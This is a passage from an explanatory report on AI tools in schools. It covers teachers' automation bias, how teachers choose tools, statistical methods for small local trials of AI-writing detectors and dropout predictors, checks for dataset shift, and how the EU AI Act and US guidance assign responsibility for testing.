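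In the lenient case, the label made no significant difference. The teachers let the algorithm's harsh marks stand more often than a human colleague's, even though they rated the algorithm well below a colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, so they did not simply trust AI more than people. This is worrying because harsh errors are realistic, as GPT-4o's low marks in the ETS test showed.

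In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how often people accepted wrong advice from AI. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which means praising specific effort, not just saying "good job". Each person judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with each type of AI help. GPT-4's verdict was wrong on four examples in each set.

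| Group | Help from AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | None | 52% | 25% | 70% |
| Tutors | Verdict only | 66% | 21% | 70% |
| Tutors | Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 16% | 73% |
| Others | None | 54% | 22% | 71% |
| Others | Verdict only | 76% | 13% | 74% |
| Others | Verdict and written reasons | 80% | 12% | 75% |

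Tutors caught about a third of the AI's errors when they saw only its verdict, and a quarter when they also saw its written reasons. Without AI, they correctly judged 48% of the examples it got wrong. The reasons made people more likely to accept both right and wrong verdicts, and did not help them tell the two apart. Tutors also took longer when they saw the reasons, about 10 seconds per example instead of 6. Highlighting the relevant words did not significantly change how often people accepted the verdicts. With or without explanations, both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

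Whether such help is worth having depends on how often the tool is right. Compared with working alone, tutors who saw only a verdict had an error rate 4.5 percentage points lower when the AI was right and 14.4 points higher when it was wrong. At 80% accuracy, the net gain was 0.8 × 4.5 − 0.2 × 14.4 = 0.7 points, and it would fall to zero at about 76% accuracy. If dataset shift lowered the tool's accuracy to 60% and tutors kept accepting its verdicts at the same rates, their error rate would be about 3 points higher than with no tool. Tutors might notice so many errors and become more careful. In this experiment, though, the first five verdicts were always correct, which may have encouraged trust.

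The effect of experience is unclear. Tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than the other participants, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the others, so the comparison shows little about veteran teachers. The Greek teachers averaged about 20 years of experience, and those who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred to AI most. *Addicted to AI?*, a 2026 survey of trainee teachers, similarly found that confidence in one's AI skills did not protect against heavy reliance. A third of respondents admitted they did not routinely verify AI output.

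There is little evidence yet on training. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training must show them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The Greek study's researchers are still developing such training.

It may be simpler to have teachers make their own judgement before they see the tool's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. One group recorded a judgement about each classroom scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. Six of the twelve recommendations agreed with experts' answers and six were misleading. The trainees who judged first were less susceptible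 to the misleading ones. ETS has a similar safeguard when it uses e-rater only to check a mark a person has already given. The drawback is that teachers still have to do the work the tool was supposed to save them.

Experiments like these may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found it and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, and the other studies with such participants found much less automation bias than the rest. Many of the rest used online workers who had no stake in the answer. The Greek experiment falls in between, because marking is part of a teacher's job but the student was a stranger. A teacher whose own student will complain about an unfair 5 has more reason to look closely. But a teacher with a hundred essays to mark has less time for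 each than someone marking a single exercise for a survey.

### What teachers look for in a tool

In the experiments, researchers gave teachers a tool's output without asking whether they would have chosen the tool. Mah, Demszky and Higgins (2025), in *How Math Teachers Are Making Decisions About Using AI*, studied how teachers make that choice, at a two-day meeting of maths teachers at Stanford. The teachers imagined a task, such as adapting an assignment for a student who reads at fourth-grade level, then listed and ranked the criteria they would use to judge an AI tool for it. No criterion dominated the 61 lists. Accuracy came first for 13% of teachers, inclusiveness for 13%, usefulness for 11% and relevance to their grade level or other context for 10%. One teacher called accuracy a "gateway", because an inaccurate tool would not be worth evaluating further.

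The teachers therefore did consider whether a tool fit their own students. Inclusiveness meant suiting people with different cultural and cognitive needs, and nearly a quarter of the teachers put either inclusiveness or context first. But they mostly wanted output that they could adapt to their classes. None of the researchers' ten categories was about evidence that a tool had worked with similar students. The teachers' wishes also conflicted, since a tool can take account of a class only if someone spends time describing it, and the description may include private information. Mah and colleagues report that working in groups with different attitudes to AI helped teachers develop more nuanced criteria, though the study had no comparison group.

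Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Relief or displacement?*, interviewed 22 teachers in a large US district whose students speak more than 160 languages. The teachers had started using generative AI because the district encouraged it, colleagues recommended it, it saved time or it gave them new ideas for lessons. One kept using it because the district's support meant "I won't get in trouble". Others held back because they lacked time, because people might see it as cheating or because of its environmental impact. The teachers also described checking facts, and removing names before pasting in students' work.

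None of the teachers' main reasons for adopting tools was evidence about students like theirs. They mentioned whether a tool fit their students mainly when its output was poor. For example, a special education teacher found that AI was not very good at writing decodable texts, which use only spelling patterns a beginner has already learned. Another teacher wanted the district to provide a list of approved tools, which would leave much of the vetting to someone else.

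Fit was much more prominent in *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair* (Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight focus groups with 26 teachers in the American Midwest. The groups discussed a range of classroom tools, including some that label students. Teachers said that engagement scores could misjudge a quiet student who was listening, a student with a disability, or one from a culture in which eye contact is disrespectful. One said that a system had flagged students as at risk when they were doing fine. Some who had used automated feedback said that it contradicted their own advice or marked synonyms as wrong, so they had to tell students which comments to ignore.

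These accounts show that teachers think about the right kinds of difference, but they don't show how often tools fail. The researchers asked specifically about failures, many of which the teachers expected but had not yet seen. Nobody checked whether the flagged students really were fine. One teacher admitted to watching flagged students differently "even when you don't mean to", which suggests that a teacher can doubt a label and still act on it.

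The type of tool may explain why fit mattered more in the focus groups. A teacher can rewrite a worksheet that doesn't suit the class before any student sees it. A risk score is about a particular student, so a teacher who knows that student can immediately compare the score with what they know.

### What teachers can add before a tool is built

Teachers can also use this knowledge earlier, when developers decide what data to collect. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2023) held ten workshops for *Is a Seat at the Table Enough?* in which teachers and machine-learning engineers specified a dataset together, usually with a student and a designer or legal expert. The 40 participants worked on imaginary tools, including dropout predictors, essay scorers and a program to detect engagement from images.

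Several of their suggestions address causes of dataset shift. The groups wanted to separate absences for medical leave from other absences, which would remove one source of concept shift. They asked for data from different subjects, grade levels and kinds of school, and from students with different language skills and disabilities, which would bring more kinds of student into the training data. They also warned that students behave differently at the start and end of a school year, that asking for parental consent could skew the sample, and that students might volunteer only their better essays.

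Teachers also questioned the labels, arguing that a label for the support a student needed would be more useful than just "at risk". They worried that essay raters would favour standard American English over the language of students' own communities.

However, teachers and students had trouble understanding how the training data relates to the data a tool receives in use. Some proposed inputs that a school could not realistically keep collecting. Developers need demographic data to compare a tool's errors across groups, and they can use it for that test while leaving it out of the model. Some participants hesitated to gather it because they assumed that the model would have to use it as an input. An engineer in the room can clear up such misunderstandings. Because the workshops produced specifications rather than working tools, nobody could measure how much the teachers' advice would have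 improved accuracy.

### Which judgements teachers can make

Teachers can best judge a single output when they know the student's work directly and form their own view before seeing the tool's. In the experiments where people accepted many errors, they were judging strangers and saw the tool's verdict first. Even under good conditions, teachers will probably correct false alarms more often than they find students the tool missed. Galici's results suggest this, and in daily use the tool gives teachers no flag to question when it misses a student.

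Deciding whether to adopt a tool is harder. Teachers can tell whether it suits their lessons and can name the groups of students it might fail, but they can't tell from a demonstration how often it fails those groups. For that they need results broken down by group, either from the vendor or from someone else with the means to run a large test. Many teachers also have little say in the decision. Some teachers in Yin and colleagues' focus groups expected to have to use any tool their district had paid for, even if it did not suit their teaching.

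The evidence is thinnest on judging when to stop using a tool, because none of these studies followed teachers while a tool got worse. Some teachers interviewed by Dangol and colleagues gave up on a prompt after rewording it several times, or cut back on AI after learning how much water it uses. Those reasons are easy to see, but a slow loss of accuracy, like that of the knowledge-tracing models, is not. A teacher who gets a new class every autumn could easily mistake it for a difference between the classes. In the examples described so far, institutions decided to stop. They can look at thousands of cases, while one teacher might see a single disputed essay in a term.

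## What a trial with one class can show

Local validation means testing a tool on students in the school or district that will use it. Suppose a school is considering an AI-writing detector, and a teacher offers to try it on a class of 30 that includes six English learners. A planned test can produce 30 results in a week, while a teacher who waits for students to dispute results may see one doubtful flag in a term.

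### Setting up the trial

The teacher first decides what a flag will lead to, because this determines which errors matter most. If a flag will start a misconduct case, the main danger is a false accusation, so the trial should measure the false positive rate at the threshold the school would use. If a flag will only prompt a conversation about drafts, the school can tolerate more false flags and may care more about the AI text that the detector misses.

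Next, the teacher collects texts whose authorship is known. If students write an essay in class under supervision, the teacher knows that no chatbot wrote it. To see what the detector misses, the teacher can have several chatbots answer the same question. The class essays should be about as long as ordinary homework, because commercial detectors make more mistakes on short texts. But students revise homework more than timed essays, so the trial's results may not fully apply to homework.

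Other tools have to be checked against other sources of answers. A teacher can mark essays before seeing an automated scorer's marks, or listen to recordings of children reading. Checking an engagement detector takes trained observers. For dropout predictions, a school can run the tool on old records of students who have since graduated or left, though those students may differ from today's.

The teacher then runs the tool on the whole class, not just on students who seem suspicious, and does not act on the results, because doing so could distort the test. If a student flagged as likely to drop out gets enough help to graduate, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

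Finally, the teacher counts the errors separately for English learners and for the other students. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, similarly recommends that education researchers who use a ready-made model label a sample of local data by hand and report errors by subgroup. Anglin also warns against using the same cases both to adjust a model and to measure its accuracy. A teacher who raises the threshold until the false flags disappear therefore needs a second class to test the new threshold.

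### What six students can tell

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of essays by English learners. Each of the six then has a 90% chance of escaping a flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six escape is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

So the teacher would more likely than not see no false flags among these students, even though the detector wrongly flags one in ten.

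We can also ask how high the true rate p could be if the teacher sees no false flags. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so 1 − p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61 and p ≈ 39%

With no false flags in the whole class of 30, the same calculation gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905, so the true rate could still be nearly 10%. For groups of this size or larger, 3 divided by the number of cases approximates this upper limit.

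Anglin gives a more common formula for the margin of error, ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of cases. For a model that correctly identifies 75% of 34 graduates, the margin is about 15 percentage points. But the formula fails when there are no errors, because p = 0 gives a margin of zero even with only six students.

Comparing two groups takes many more students. Suppose the true false positive rates are 5% for other students and 15% for English learners. A test at the usual 5% significance level uses the number 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) adds 0.84. The number needed in each group is roughly

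n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01 ≈ 137

A slightly different version of the formula gives 141, so 140 is a reasonable target. With six English learners per class, that would take 24 classes. But each class has four times as many other students, so about 110 English learners, or 19 classes, would be enough in practice.

A trial with one class can still show that a detector works very badly for those students. The detectors in the 2023 TOEFL test wrongly flagged 61% of essays on average. At that rate, the chance of no false flags among six learners is only about 0.4% (0.39⁶), and the chance of at least three is 83%. If a vendor claims a 1% rate, two or more false flags among the six would cast serious doubt on the claim, because at that rate this would happen in only about one class in 700.

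However, a trial with one class cannot show that a detector is fair. If the detector wrongly flags two of the six English learners and one of the other 24 students, the teacher has good reason to doubt the 1% claim but only weak evidence of unequal treatment. If three false flags were spread at random over the class, at least two would fall on English learners about 9% of the time.

Testing five essays from each English learner would give 30 essays, but errors on the same student's essays are probably correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the 30 essays provide about as much information as 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10 essays by different students. The teacher needs essays from more students, which means working with other teachers.

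### Checks that need no right answers

Without known answers, a school can still check whether its students' inputs resemble the training data, provided the vendor shares enough information. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to do this. One measures the gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of each input, such as absences, much as Yao and colleagues did for community colleges. With 40 inputs, some gaps will look large by chance, so the method divides the usual 5% significance level by 40. For a class of 30 compared with a very large training set, a gap would have to reach about 35 percentage points to count. If 70% of the training students missed fewer than five days of school, the check would flag a difference only if about 35% of the class or fewer did.

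A second method trains another classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as in the reweighting described earlier, and tests it on cases left out of its training. If that classifier does no better than guessing, the method has found no difference. A third method compares only the tool's outputs. For example, if a dropout tool flagged 4% of students in the vendor's test and flags 15% at the new school, something has changed. Comparing outputs worked best overall in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, but the experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, not school records.

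Rabanser and colleagues note that data changes constantly, often with little effect on accuracy, and that nobody can calculate the error on new cases directly without the right answers. They suggest finding the cases that look most unlike the old data and checking the tool's answers on those. A school could use this method to decide which essays to mark by hand first. The error rate on those essays can't be taken as the rate for all students, because the school chose them for being unusual.

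None of these checks can detect pure concept shift, which leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a finance paper about models that rank shares, gives the proof. Everything calculated from the inputs, including the model's predictions and its measure of uncertainty, also keeps the same distribution, so a detector that uses only these numbers can do no better than chance.

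Attendance in Chicago high schools shows how this could happen. The UChicago Consortium (2025), a research group, found that students still classified as English learners in ninth grade were very likely to graduate only if their attendance was above 95%. For former English learners and students who had never been English learners, 90% was enough. Suppose two schools have identical attendance records, but one has many more current English learners. Comparing attendance would show no difference between the schools, but a dropout tool that used attendance and ignored English learner status could underestimate the risk at the school with more English learners.

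Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) uses the model's confidence. If a model is 80% accurate on old cases, the method finds the confidence level that 80% of its predictions on those cases exceed. If only 65% of its predictions on new cases exceed that level, the method estimates its new accuracy as 65%. On standard test collections, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the paper also proves that, in general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor, so any such method relies on assumptions about the kind of shift.

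### Predictions that are confident and wrong

Many tools report how confident they are, and a busy teacher might check only the uncertain cases. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022), presented at the LAK conference in March 2023, Galici, Käser and colleagues studied what that teacher would miss. They used six courses from a European university, including the linear algebra course in Galici's experiment with teachers. In three of the courses, 147 to 292 students each prepared online before class. The other three were open online courses with 2,423 to 18,702 students.

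For each course, the researchers trained a random forest and a neural network to use students' clicks to predict who would fail. They called a prediction confident if the probability of failing was at most 25% or at least 75%. In the three smaller courses, the neural network's confident errors outnumbered its uncertain predictions. The random forest was about as accurate overall but more often uncertain, and it made fewer confident errors. A school that compared the two only on accuracy would miss this difference.

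Confident errors were rarer in the open courses, but these had many more students. In the largest affected course the researchers describe, the 2% of students who received confident errors numbered more than 300. Across the courses, the models confidently predicted a pass for students who failed about as often as they confidently predicted a fail for students who passed. The test students came from the same courses as the training students, so a model used at a new school could make more of these errors.

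Galici and colleagues suggest that the models lacked information about what students were doing or already knew. A student who often pauses and replays videos may be struggling or thinking carefully. In an imagined example, most past students already knew the maths, so the model learned that little time on videos predicted success. It then predicted with high confidence that a weak student would pass, when that student had stopped watching because the videos were too hard.

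A second model to detect confident errors is unlikely to solve the problem. The researchers point out that if it could identify them from the same data, developers could use that information to improve the first model. They tried to explain the errors with 45 measures of behaviour plus gender and geographic origin, but these explained fairly little. That is weak evidence, though, because they coded confident correct predictions as 0, uncertain ones as 1 and confident errors as 2, as if these categories were points on a scale.

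The researchers also surveyed 112 education experts, 6.5% of those invited, and described to them a hypothetical tool that would warn instructors when a prediction might be confidently wrong. 82% of respondents said they would feel better assisted by it. But by the researchers' own argument, a tool probably could not produce such warnings reliably. In a local trial, it is safer to check a random sample of all predictions, including the confident ones.

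### Pooling results across schools

A tool that gives probabilities needs a larger trial than one that only gives flags, because the school must also check calibration. The best guidance on sample size comes from medicine. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 people who have the outcome and ideally 200 or more. If 5% of students drop out, a trial needs about 2,000 students to include 100 dropouts.

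Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as only a starting point, since the number of people needed depends on the model and on the people it is used for. In their example, a precise test of calibration for a model predicting which Covid patients would get worse needed 949 patients, 408 of whom got worse. They also simulated trials of 100 patients with a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients given a 90% risk, the estimated share who got worse ranged from about 60% to 100%, so a small trial could easily make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

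Six school districts near Seattle pooled their records to test a simple early warning rule. It flagged ninth-graders who had failed a course and missed at least six days, or who had been suspended or expelled. People wrote this rule, but a trained classifier can be tested the same way. Hanson's *English Learner Early Warning Systems* reports the results for 9,595 students who started ninth grade in 2008–09. The dropout numbers in the table are calculated from its rates.

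| Group | Students | Dropouts | Dropouts the rule flagged | Flagged students who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never English learners | 6,943 | about 361 | 48.1% | 10.7% |
| Former learners, proficient by grade 6 | 1,103 | about 34 | 47.1% | 6.7% |
| Former learners, proficient in grade 7 or later | 216 | about 19 | 31.6% | 8.7% |
| Current learners who arrived by grade 6 | 729 | about 49 | 49.0% | 9.6% |
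| Current learners who arrived in grade 7 or later | 604 | about 54 | 24.1% | 15.5% |

The rule caught only about 13 of the 54 dropouts among the most recent arrivals, half the rate for students who had never been English learners. That gap is too large to be chance. A flag was more likely to be right for a recent arrival, but about 8% of unflagged recent arrivals dropped out, compared with 3.5% of unflagged students who had never been learners. Treating all English learners as one group would have hidden much of this problem, because the rule worked about as well for learners who had arrived earlier as for students who had never been learners.

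Even six districts did not have enough dropouts to measure the rule's accuracy precisely for every group. Among students who had recently become proficient, the rule caught about six of the 19 dropouts, and the margin of error for that share is about 21 percentage points.

The Chicago study, which followed 185,441 students, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Grades were the best single predictor of graduation for every group of English learners, and the UChicago Consortium says schools do not need separate warning systems for them. This is compatible with the Washington finding because the Chicago researchers examined which information predicts graduation, while the Washington study tested one rule with fixed cutoffs and without grade averages. The same information can be useful for two groups that need different cutoffs, as the attendance figures show.

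A school with few students in a group can also use results from other schools. *Illuminating School Performance Measures* (Forrow, Gill and Starling, 2023) describes a statistical method that estimates a school's performance by combining its own result with results from other schools and earlier years. The same method could also make estimates of a classifier's error rates more stable. In a simplified version, the school's own result gets a weight of n/(n + k), where n is its number of students in the group and k is larger when schools tend to be alike. Suppose a detector wrongly flags three of six English learners at one school and 12% across the district. If k is 20, the school's own result gets a weight of 6/26, and the combined estimate is about 21%.

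Chance affects this estimate less than the school's own 50%, but the estimate assumes that the school resembles the others. If its students are different, the method will understate the problem, so schools that pool results should also keep each school's own counts. They should all use the same version of the tool, the same threshold and the same way of establishing the right answer. They should also report trials that found nothing, or the pooled rate will be too high. Even if a detector's true false positive rate is 1%, about six in every 100 classes with six English learners will see at least one false flag.

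### The cost in privacy and time

Results for small groups can reveal individual students. If a school reports that the detector flagged one of six English learners in a class, colleagues may be able to guess who it was. US states set a minimum group size for school data, which the Data Quality Campaign (2017) describes as the lowest number that avoids such disclosure. In Pennsylvania, Forrow and colleagues found that borrowing information could make results more reliable while lowering the minimum for judging school performance from 20 students to 10, which is still more than the six English learners in this example.

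Pooling makes the reported groups larger, but someone has to collect each school's data. For a simple trial, each school could send only how many students in each group were tested and how many were wrongly flagged. A study that follows students for years needs individual records that can be linked over time, which creates a greater privacy risk. Even the teacher's own trial may involve sending students' essays to a company. Removing names helps, but an essay about a student's family can still identify its writer.

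Testing also takes time. At ten minutes an essay, marking 30 essays to test an automated scorer takes five hours, and doing this for 24 classes would take 120 hours. Dropout predictions take far longer to test. *Are two commonly used early warning indicators accurate predictors of dropout* (Deussen, Hanson and Bisht, 2017) reports that the Washington districts had used their common indicators since 2011. The report came out in March 2017, more than eight years after the students it covered had started ninth grade.

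Anglin advises researchers to keep checking a model's accuracy, since a good result may not last. Schools could share the work of repeating a short trial of an essay scorer or AI-writing detector each year or after a major update. For dropout predictions, more teachers can add students to the trial, but they will still have to wait just as long to learn which students drop out.

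## Who is expected to check a tool: laws, guidance and vendor documents

Testing a tool reliably usually takes more students and time than one teacher has. Governments can require vendors or school authorities to do this testing, or they can rely on teachers to notice when a tool goes wrong. US federal guidance has relied mostly on teachers, while the European Union has given most legal duties to companies and schools.

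### The US Department of Education's 2023 report

The U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023) describes AI models as brittle and says they "can't perform well when contexts change". That is too strong as a general rule, since the dropout models that four universities exchanged worked about as well as local ones. But the department was right that a change of setting can make a model perform much worse.

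The department illustrates what a program may miss with three imagined students who make the same mistake in maths. One has a vision problem, one misunderstands the concept and one has just had a frustrating time in the playground. A program given only the wrong answer would treat them alike. If one of these causes is more common in a new school, the result is concept shift, as with the cancelled buses. The department concludes that teachers should stay "at the helm of major instructional decisions".

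It also thought teachers would need a good deal of support:

- time to learn about bias and to take part in choosing and evaluating tools
- training in the risks of AI and in when to rely on their own judgement
- explanations of what data a program had about a student and which factors influenced its advice
- information from developers about how bias could arise and what they had done about it
- the ability to override the program

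The department gave the example of classroom products that considered only a student's last three maths problems. A teacher who knew this could see why such a product had ignored a student's disability. The department also conceded that keeping teachers "in the loop" could add to their workload. It cited research in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot they had been told was broken. The later experiments in which teachers let wrong marks stand are more direct evidence that teachers may trust a faulty tool.

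The report has no legal force, so a teacher would get this support only if a district or vendor chose to provide it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Handout* on the report calls for voluntary disclosures, checklists for buying technology and possibly new regulation. It also asks researchers to find out "for whom and under what conditions" AI works in education.

Federal policy has since put more emphasis on adoption. In March 2025 the department closed its Office of Educational Technology, which had produced the report. In April President Trump signed an executive order to promote AI education and teacher training. In July the department sent schools a letter explaining how they could spend federal grants on AI. In the letter, the department kept the principle that educators should lead, but it did not require anyone to test a tool on local students.

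### Which school tools the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops and sells a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In education the deployer is normally the school or education authority, not the individual teacher. Most of the act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists four such uses in education: deciding admission or assigning students to programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits a student, and monitoring students for cheating during tests.

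The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) explain these categories. The table applies the draft to the kinds of tool described so far.

| Tool | Use | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement detector | Shows teachers estimates based on clicks | Not high-risk |
| Dropout prediction | Helps decide a student's course level | Probably high-risk |
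| Dropout prediction | Prompts a conversation with a counsellor | Unclear |
| AI-writing detector | Checks homework | Probably not high-risk |
| Essay scorer | Gives marks that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
| Essay scorer | Gives feedback only | Not high-risk |
| Reading program | Gives feedback to the learner only | Not high-risk |
| Reading program | Helps decide grades or placement | Probably high-risk |

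The uncertain entries are inferences, because the European Commission gives no example of dropout prediction and discusses checking homework for plagiarism but not for AI writing. It places these plagiarism checks outside the high-risk category because students do homework without supervision, and the same reasoning would cover AI-writing detectors. The examples are not exhaustive and may change, according to the Commission's web page for the draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

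The classification depends on a tool's purpose, not its error rate. This is practical because regulators know what a tool is for before anyone has measured its errors, but it can leave out tools with serious consequences. An accusation of cheating can harm a student as much as a bad mark. Yet the high-risk duties would probably not apply to a detector that often misjudges English learners' homework, while they would apply to an essay scorer that was equally accurate for everyone if its marks counted.

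Some tools within the four categories are also exempt because they play only a minor part in a decision. The Commission's examples include a program that a supervisor uses during an online test to confirm or reject an existing suspicion of cheating. The finding that trainee teachers who made their own judgement first were less easily misled by AI gives this some support. But the supervisor still chooses whom to check, so students who attract more suspicion would also face more false confirmations. The exemption does not cover tools that profile individual students, and it is hard to see how a program could analyse a student's typing for signs of cheating without profiling the student.

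### Emotions inferred from faces and from clicks

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera system that labels students as bored or frustrated is therefore illegal in an ordinary lesson, even if its labels are accurate.

The ban may not cover engagement detectors that use click logs. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, so on a literal reading it could apply to any program that infers boredom. But the act separately defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, though courts could still read it more broadly.

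On the narrower reading, the legal question is whether a log contains biometric data. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers data from technical processing of a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", such as facial images. The number of hints a student requests does not seem to qualify, but typing rhythm counts as biometric under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. A developer who added keystroke timing to a click-based detector could therefore turn a permitted product into a banned one. A developer whose detector looks only for gaming the system has a further defence, because gaming is a behaviour rather than an emotion.

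A click-based detector that falls outside the ban is probably also exempt from the high-risk duties. The high-risk category for emotion recognition also covers only systems that use biometric data, and the Commission's draft excludes software that tracks engagement to inform teachers. The detectors that failed to transfer to rural students could therefore be sold without any duty under the act to test them in rural schools.

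### What providers and schools will have to do

For high-risk tools, the act divides the work as follows. Article 4 applies to other AI tools as well.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | What may reach a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Use data suited to the people and setting | Nothing directly |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions with accuracy and known limits | The instructions, if the school shares them |
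| 14 | Provider | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Warnings, explanations and a way to override |
| 26 | School or authority | Appoint competent overseers and monitor use | Training and authority, if the teacher is an overseer |
| 27 | Public bodies and private ones providing public services | Assess effects on people's rights before use | Nothing directly |
| 4 | Provider and school | Support staff's AI literacy | Some training, with no guaranteed level |

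Article 10 comes closest to a rule about dataset shift. It requires training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Providers must also consider the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system. In the notation used earlier, the provider must keep p(x), the mix in its data, reasonably close to q(x), the mix among future students.

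The act sets no number for "sufficiently". In the research on tools that score science answers, about 1,000 English learners were enough and 200 were possibly too few, but those figures may not hold for essays or speech. Technical standards are meant to make such duties more concrete. Davenport convenes one of the groups working on them. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late.

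*Article 13* of the act (European Commission's online text) requires the provider to give the school instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups and describe the data, but only "when appropriate". A provider could argue that reporting results by first language was not appropriate, perhaps because it had never collected students' first languages. A regulator could answer that Article 10 required the provider to consider the people the tool was meant for.

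The provider also defines the tool's intended purpose. If the instructions limit an essay scorer to students who have studied English for at least three years, the provider has no duty to report how it performs on recent arrivals. A school that uses it on them anyway breaks its duty to follow the instructions. A narrow purpose can therefore shift responsibility to the school, but it also gives the school a clear warning.

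*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, sets out the school's duties. The people who oversee a tool must have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support. If the school controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The school must also tell students when a high-risk tool makes or helps make decisions about them.

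The input-data duty is hard to apply to a class. A school can correct attendance records that mix medical leave with truancy, but it can't make its students resemble those in the provider's data. Article 26 doesn't expressly require a school to compare its students with the provider's or to measure the tool's error rate on its own students. The school must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions will produce weak monitoring. If the school has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

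It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose requires it. To check dropout predictions, a school has to save them for years, within the limits of data protection law.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice unexpected performance and disregard or reverse an output. It also mentions automation bias by name. In the experiment with tutors, though, written explanations made people accept more of the AI's wrong verdicts. A provider that added explanations to meet this duty could therefore make oversight worse.

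Under Article 27, public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the particular risks to those groups. This duty is the most likely to make a school think about its own students, but in similar cases the school may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. A school that copies the provider's assessment could overlook how its own students differ.

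### Delays, lighter training duties and optional bias checks

Schools do not yet have to meet most of these requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), advises organisations to keep preparing because the duties have not changed and take considerable time to meet.

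The high-risk duties will apply to tools already on the market by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Dataset shift can make a tool less accurate without any change in its design, so it would not trigger the duties on its own. A private school could go on using an old essay scorer without the duties ever applying, even as its scoring became less accurate.

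The duty to support AI literacy is already in force and covers all AI tools, but the same regulation weakened it. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, considering the people on whom the tools are used. They need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends keeping records of training but explains that the act requires no standard course or certificate. A teacher might get a useful session on how a detector treats English learners, or only a general introduction to chatbots.

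The new Article 4a lets a school process sensitive data, such as students' ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias that could lead to discrimination or other serious harm. The European Union regulation states that this permission creates no obligation to check for bias. It also forbids passing the data to other parties and requires its deletion afterwards. Schools that want to pool results would therefore have to share totals that identify nobody instead of individual records.

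### When a school turns a chatbot into a marking system

When a teacher uses a general chatbot to mark essays, its developer may never have intended it for that purpose. Under Article 25 of the act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Once the high-risk duties apply, a school that adopts a chatbot for marks that count towards final grades could become responsible for the data, testing and documentation, as well as for using it carefully.

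Few schools could meet those duties alone. The 2026 amendments require the original developer to help by sharing the system's known limitations, how it fails and enough access to test it. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this obligation by excluding grading in its terms. If a teacher ignored those terms, the school would have a provider's duties but no right to the developer's help.

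### England's standards for generative AI

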